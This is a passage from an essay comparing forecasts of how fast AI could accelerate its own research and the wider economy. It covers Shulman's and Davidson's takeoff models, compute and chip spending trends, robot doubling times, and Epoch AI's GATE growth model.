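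The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that split to every firm and year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the model's estimate could be badly wrong.

The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near the largest scale. Shulman accepted that such experiments would take a lot of compute and expected AIs to learn more from small networks and short problems. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, small experiments remove the bottleneck only if AIs keep getting better at generalising from them. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same factor.

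Davidson also recognises that expensive experiments and months-long training runs could slow the step from AGI to superintelligence. He still keeps his estimate, and notes that AI would probably be speeding up chip design and production by then.

### What AI contributes now

AI has already made small improvements to its own training. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu gave the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. This cannot be compared with Shulman's marker because it is a single saving, not a measure of how much more researchers get done.

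Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%. That gain is closer to what Shulman had in mind. If such gains compound, five points make research about 54% more productive and eight points roughly double its productivity. AI could therefore reach Shulman's marker while each point still added less than the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Research would be faster, but any further acceleration would depend on more staff, chips or other outside inputs.

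The 9% is a rough figure based on reported gains among AI engineers. Those gains may overstate the gain to research as a whole if ideas or experiments limit its pace. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI becomes much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. AI could then reach Shulman's marker while still far from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

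## Spending, chips and the growth of the physical economy

AI can advance quickly even when AI systems do little of the research, because developers can buy more chips. In 2023, spending was the fastest-growing of the three factors in effective compute. Shulman and Davidson both expect spending on the largest training runs to rise rapidly and then grow more slowly, because companies can move chips, factories and engineers from other uses to AI only once.

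### A rise that can happen once

When Shulman spoke to Patel, estimates of GPT-4's training cost ranged from $50 million to $100 million. Shulman was sure that companies would pay $1 billion for a training run, and he thought they could go up to $100 billion if each larger model kept opening up new uses. Existing chip factories could supply a $100 billion run. In 2021, Nvidia had accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue, and most of its chips were not for AI, so TSMC could make more than ten times as many AI chips by switching production from other products. A $1 trillion run would require new factories, which take years to build.

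Shulman estimated that a future chip doing the work of a top software engineer around the clock might earn close to $10 million a year, while the chips of 2023 cost tens of thousands of dollars. At those returns, buyers could afford to pay ten times as much to get factories built sooner. But if AI was still far from that level after a $100 billion training run, the money and researchers available for it would grow only as fast as the economy and the population. Shulman therefore thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in the ten years after 2023 than in any later decade of the century.

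Davidson represents the same rise with two growth rates that apply after the "wake up". The share of the world's compute used by the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, typically about 10%. Worldwide spending on compute doubles only about every three years. He based the slower rate on semiconductor revenues, how long chip factories take to build, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Once spending on a single run reaches 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, it grows no faster than the economy, though most simulations reach AGI before then.

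With the two rates combined, the cost of the largest run doubles about every six months, which matches the rate Shulman quoted from Epoch AI. Davidson also gives the growth of the share as 72%. With his continuous compounding, the share would then only double each year, and the cost of the largest run would double about every nine months.

This one-off rise is a reason to expect a faster takeoff if AGI is easy to train. In that case, the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, so developers could cross much of the remaining gap to AGI just by using a larger share.

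### Why the dates differ

Davidson's dates for AGI depend heavily on how much compute he assumes it takes to train. He ran the simulations with the Bio Anchors distribution, adjusted so that the median was about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and again with a median of about 10^31. The table shows when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks:

| Percentile | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
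|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2055 |

The lower requirement also shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Changes in how the inputs grow affect the dates less. Davidson estimates that AI's help with research and the economy brings AGI forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors, and faster growth in training budgets by about two.

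Shulman told Patel that the compute a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute would almost certainly be too little to produce AGI, and that the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force would almost certainly be enough. In the 2000s, he spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, such as 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations.

On this view, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how much of the range developers cover that year. Training compute had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952, nearly half of them after 2010. Shulman expected the current rise to cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years. Assuming AGI is possible, that alone would put about half of his probability of AGI in those years. He thought the rapid progress of language models supported this.

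Shulman's examples centre on 10^30 operations, close to the median in Davidson's second set of simulations. The median date in that set, 2034, is also close to the end of Shulman's ten years. The match is rough because Shulman did not tie his figures to 2020 algorithms, but it suggests that Shulman and Davidson differ over dates mainly because they assume different training requirements. A year later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that the transition to an AI-run economy would more likely than not begin within 20 years, which is consistent with either of Davidson's medians.

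### Chips and spending in 2026

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than Davidson's model would suggest. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. Just after the wake-up in Davidson's model, worldwide spending on compute and the FLOP that each dollar buys each double about every three years, so the computing power bought each year doubles about every 18 months.

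These figures are not directly comparable, because Davidson drew his rate partly from the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry, and sales of AI chips can grow faster than the industry as factories switch to making them. Shulman expected this kind of switch, so the faster growth fits his account. But that growth can't continue once most suitable factories are making AI chips.

Capital spending is also rising quickly. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies' spending was set to rise 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. Spending that doubled in three years would grow only 26% a year. But the companies' figures include buildings, power equipment and some spending unrelated to AI, and the chips they buy are also used to serve customers and run experiments. The total is therefore a poor measure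 of how close anyone is to a $100 billion training run.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI added that the chips being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. This fits Davidson's finding that a shortage of compute for running AIs rarely holds back automation.

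### From software to robots

Shulman expects AI to move into physical industry as the easy software gains run out. It would start with existing machines, but when he spoke to Patel the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. He therefore looked to the car industry, which made more than 60 million cars a year. He calculated that factories producing the same total weight of machines could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

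The arithmetic works if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a robot about 90 kilograms, but weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Shulman acknowledges that good robots cost more per kilogram than cars and that robot hands are especially scarce. He cites as a precedent the conversion of American factories to military production in the Second World War, which took several years even for products people already knew how to make.

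At first, people would do the physical work. An AI could watch through a phone or headset and tell an untrained worker what to do. Shulman guesses that physical motions make up about 10% of work today, so a rich country could expand its manual labour roughly tenfold by moving office workers into it. He also thinks AI guidance could bring workers around the world closer to the productivity of rich countries. That might raise output five- to tenfold, ignoring the time needed to build tools for these workers.

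Eventually, robots would build most of the new robots and factories. To estimate how fast the number of robots could double, Shulman starts with how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An industrial robot costs about $50,000. If it could do the work of a top factory worker around the clock, it might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. At $300,000 a year, it would pay for itself in two months.

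Expanding this quickly would make equipment much more expensive. Factory owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but in an economy that doubles every year they would have to recover most of it in the first year. Shulman estimates that this raises capital costs tenfold. He expects mass production, better technology and not having to pay human wages to cut costs by at least as much. In the $300,000 example, the higher capital cost lengthens the payback time to 20 months, and a tenfold saving brings it back to two months. A threefold saving would leave it at about seven. Shulman concludes that the robot population could at first double in less than a year, and later in months.

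These payback times are based on today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful. A robot that earns back its price in two months also hasn't necessarily built another robot in that time. Shulman recognises that financial and physical returns would diverge, so he also looks at physical measures. He told 80,000 Hours that the best solar panels, in very sunny places, return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He thinks further improvements could allow energy production to double in about a month.

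He also points out that some cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. These examples show that fast replication is physically possible, but not that engineers can match it with metal and silicon. The claim that robots could double in months therefore depends on large cost savings that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Shulman's replies to economists

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most economists give a very low probability to growth speeding up even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Their main reason is the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheap and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Farming, for example, once made up most of the economy and is now a small part of it. If AI improved only some industries, the others would come to make up most of the economy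 and hold back total growth.

Shulman thinks economists often get this result by assuming that AI will fail at some human job, such as management or marketing, when the question is what would happen if AI could do all of them. Even with a real bottleneck, the economy might grow enormously before it slowed. If a sector that AI can't improve grew from 1% of the economy to 99% while the output of everything else rose a thousandfold, he estimates that people would be consuming at least a hundred times as much as before.

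Interviewer Rob Wiblin asked why decades of better computers had not already raised growth. Shulman answered that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, and that until recently the world's chips together had far less computing power than its human brains. In the past, each doubling of compute raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects the revenue gain per doubling of compute to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace workers. This is one of his more testable predictions, because the change should appear before full automation.

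Shulman had a similar answer to the objection that chip factories take years to build. Companies such as TSMC expand cautiously because they could be left with idle plants and struggle to find enough skilled engineers. Shulman argued that very high demand would remove the risk of idle plants, and that AI would make up for the shortage of engineers. In 2023, TSMC said that AI chips made up 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought this forecast was too low.

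Shulman finds it harder to dismiss steps that take a fixed amount of time, because extra workers can't shorten them. Pregnancy, for example, helps limit human population growth to about 4% a year. A crystal that had to grow slowly, or an experiment that took years, could limit robot production in the same way. He expects simulations and parallel experiments to avoid most such delays. He said he had found no good candidate for a delay that would prevent fast growth, and invited others to suggest some.

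### Physical limits in Davidson's model

Davidson's model has no equivalent of Shulman's robot factories. It assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of the economy's tasks, which neither people nor AIs can take over. Davidson estimates that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, but could raise the output of hardware research about a hundredfold because it depends less on equipment. He calls these figures a "wild guess".

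The sixfold limit is less of a disagreement with Shulman than it seems, because it is close to the five- to tenfold gain he expects when AI directs human workers, before robots multiply. Equipment also accumulates in Davidson's simulations as the economy grows. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go and 0.7 years with one to go. Davidson thinks these times are too short, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

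On the other hand, the model underestimates growth in one respect. In the model, AI speeds up research only on software and computer hardware, so better robots, materials or power plants do not add to growth. This omission matters most after AGI, when most of Shulman's robot expansion takes place.

Davidson also personally forecasts very fast growth. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he guesses that a couple of successive doublings of world output will each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that later doublings will each take slightly more than half as long as the one before. He puts the latest doubling at 19 years, so after two of the larger reductions a doubling would take between 1.2 and 2.1 years, and within two more doublings it would take less than a year. He later returned to the physical economy in work with Rose Hadshar on an "industrial explosion".

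### Epoch AI's growth models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined economists' objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They focused on whether AI could raise growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that, given their calculations, it was hard to find plausible parameter values at which the objections ruled out explosive growth.

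AI could accelerate economic growth mainly because investment can produce more AI workers, while the human workforce grows slowly. If doubling the workers, machines and other inputs more than doubles output, growth accelerates when the workforce expands with investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that growth could be explosive even if doubling the inputs only doubled output, as long as the AI workforce expanded fast enough.

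Erdil later started *GATE*, which simulates the whole economy. It keeps effective compute, diminishing returns to research and task bottlenecks from Davidson's model, but sets the bottleneck parameter at −0.65 instead of −0.5. With half of all tasks automated, unlimited AI work could therefore multiply output by at most 5.8, compared with 8 in Davidson's model.

GATE's biggest change is how it determines investment. Davidson admits his model does not represent anyone's incentives to invest, and he calls its assumptions about spending "hacky". GATE replaces the wake-up with an imaginary planner who foresees the benefits of automation and chooses how much to spend on chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. GATE also makes compute more expensive when the planner expands it quickly.

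GATE also treats research and physical work differently. Progress in software and hardware depends on how much money the planner spends on research, so adding AI researchers doesn't directly speed it up. Potlogea and Ho say that this rules out the usual kind of software explosion. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%. GATE therefore can't be used to test the feedback loop at the centre of Shulman's and Davidson's accounts. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace all human labour, including manual work, which removes the shortage of robots that Shulman tries to solve.

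Even without a software explosion, GATE projects very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

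With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

The projections for investment are much less believable. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and roughly 60 times the capital spending of the four large technology companies that year. The first two obstacles reduce the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They also call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In a later review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as a future task. Until that is done, GATE is better evidence about how automation could affect growth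 than about when it could do so.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* challenged the idea that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up research. It argued that researchers have to act independently, handle images and other kinds of data, and keep track of long projects, as well as reason. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research. Research has also accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity.

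Shulman partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that AI would raise output both by speeding up innovation and by removing the limit that the human workforce places on physical industry. But an activity can be a small part of the economy and still determine how fast AI progresses. Epoch AI's argument implies a slower takeoff only if AI can't automate AI research much earlier than other work, or if that research can't advance far without the money and chips that broad automation would provide. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave a fairly slow forecast of his own. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or around 2045, two years later than Davidson's median for AGI.
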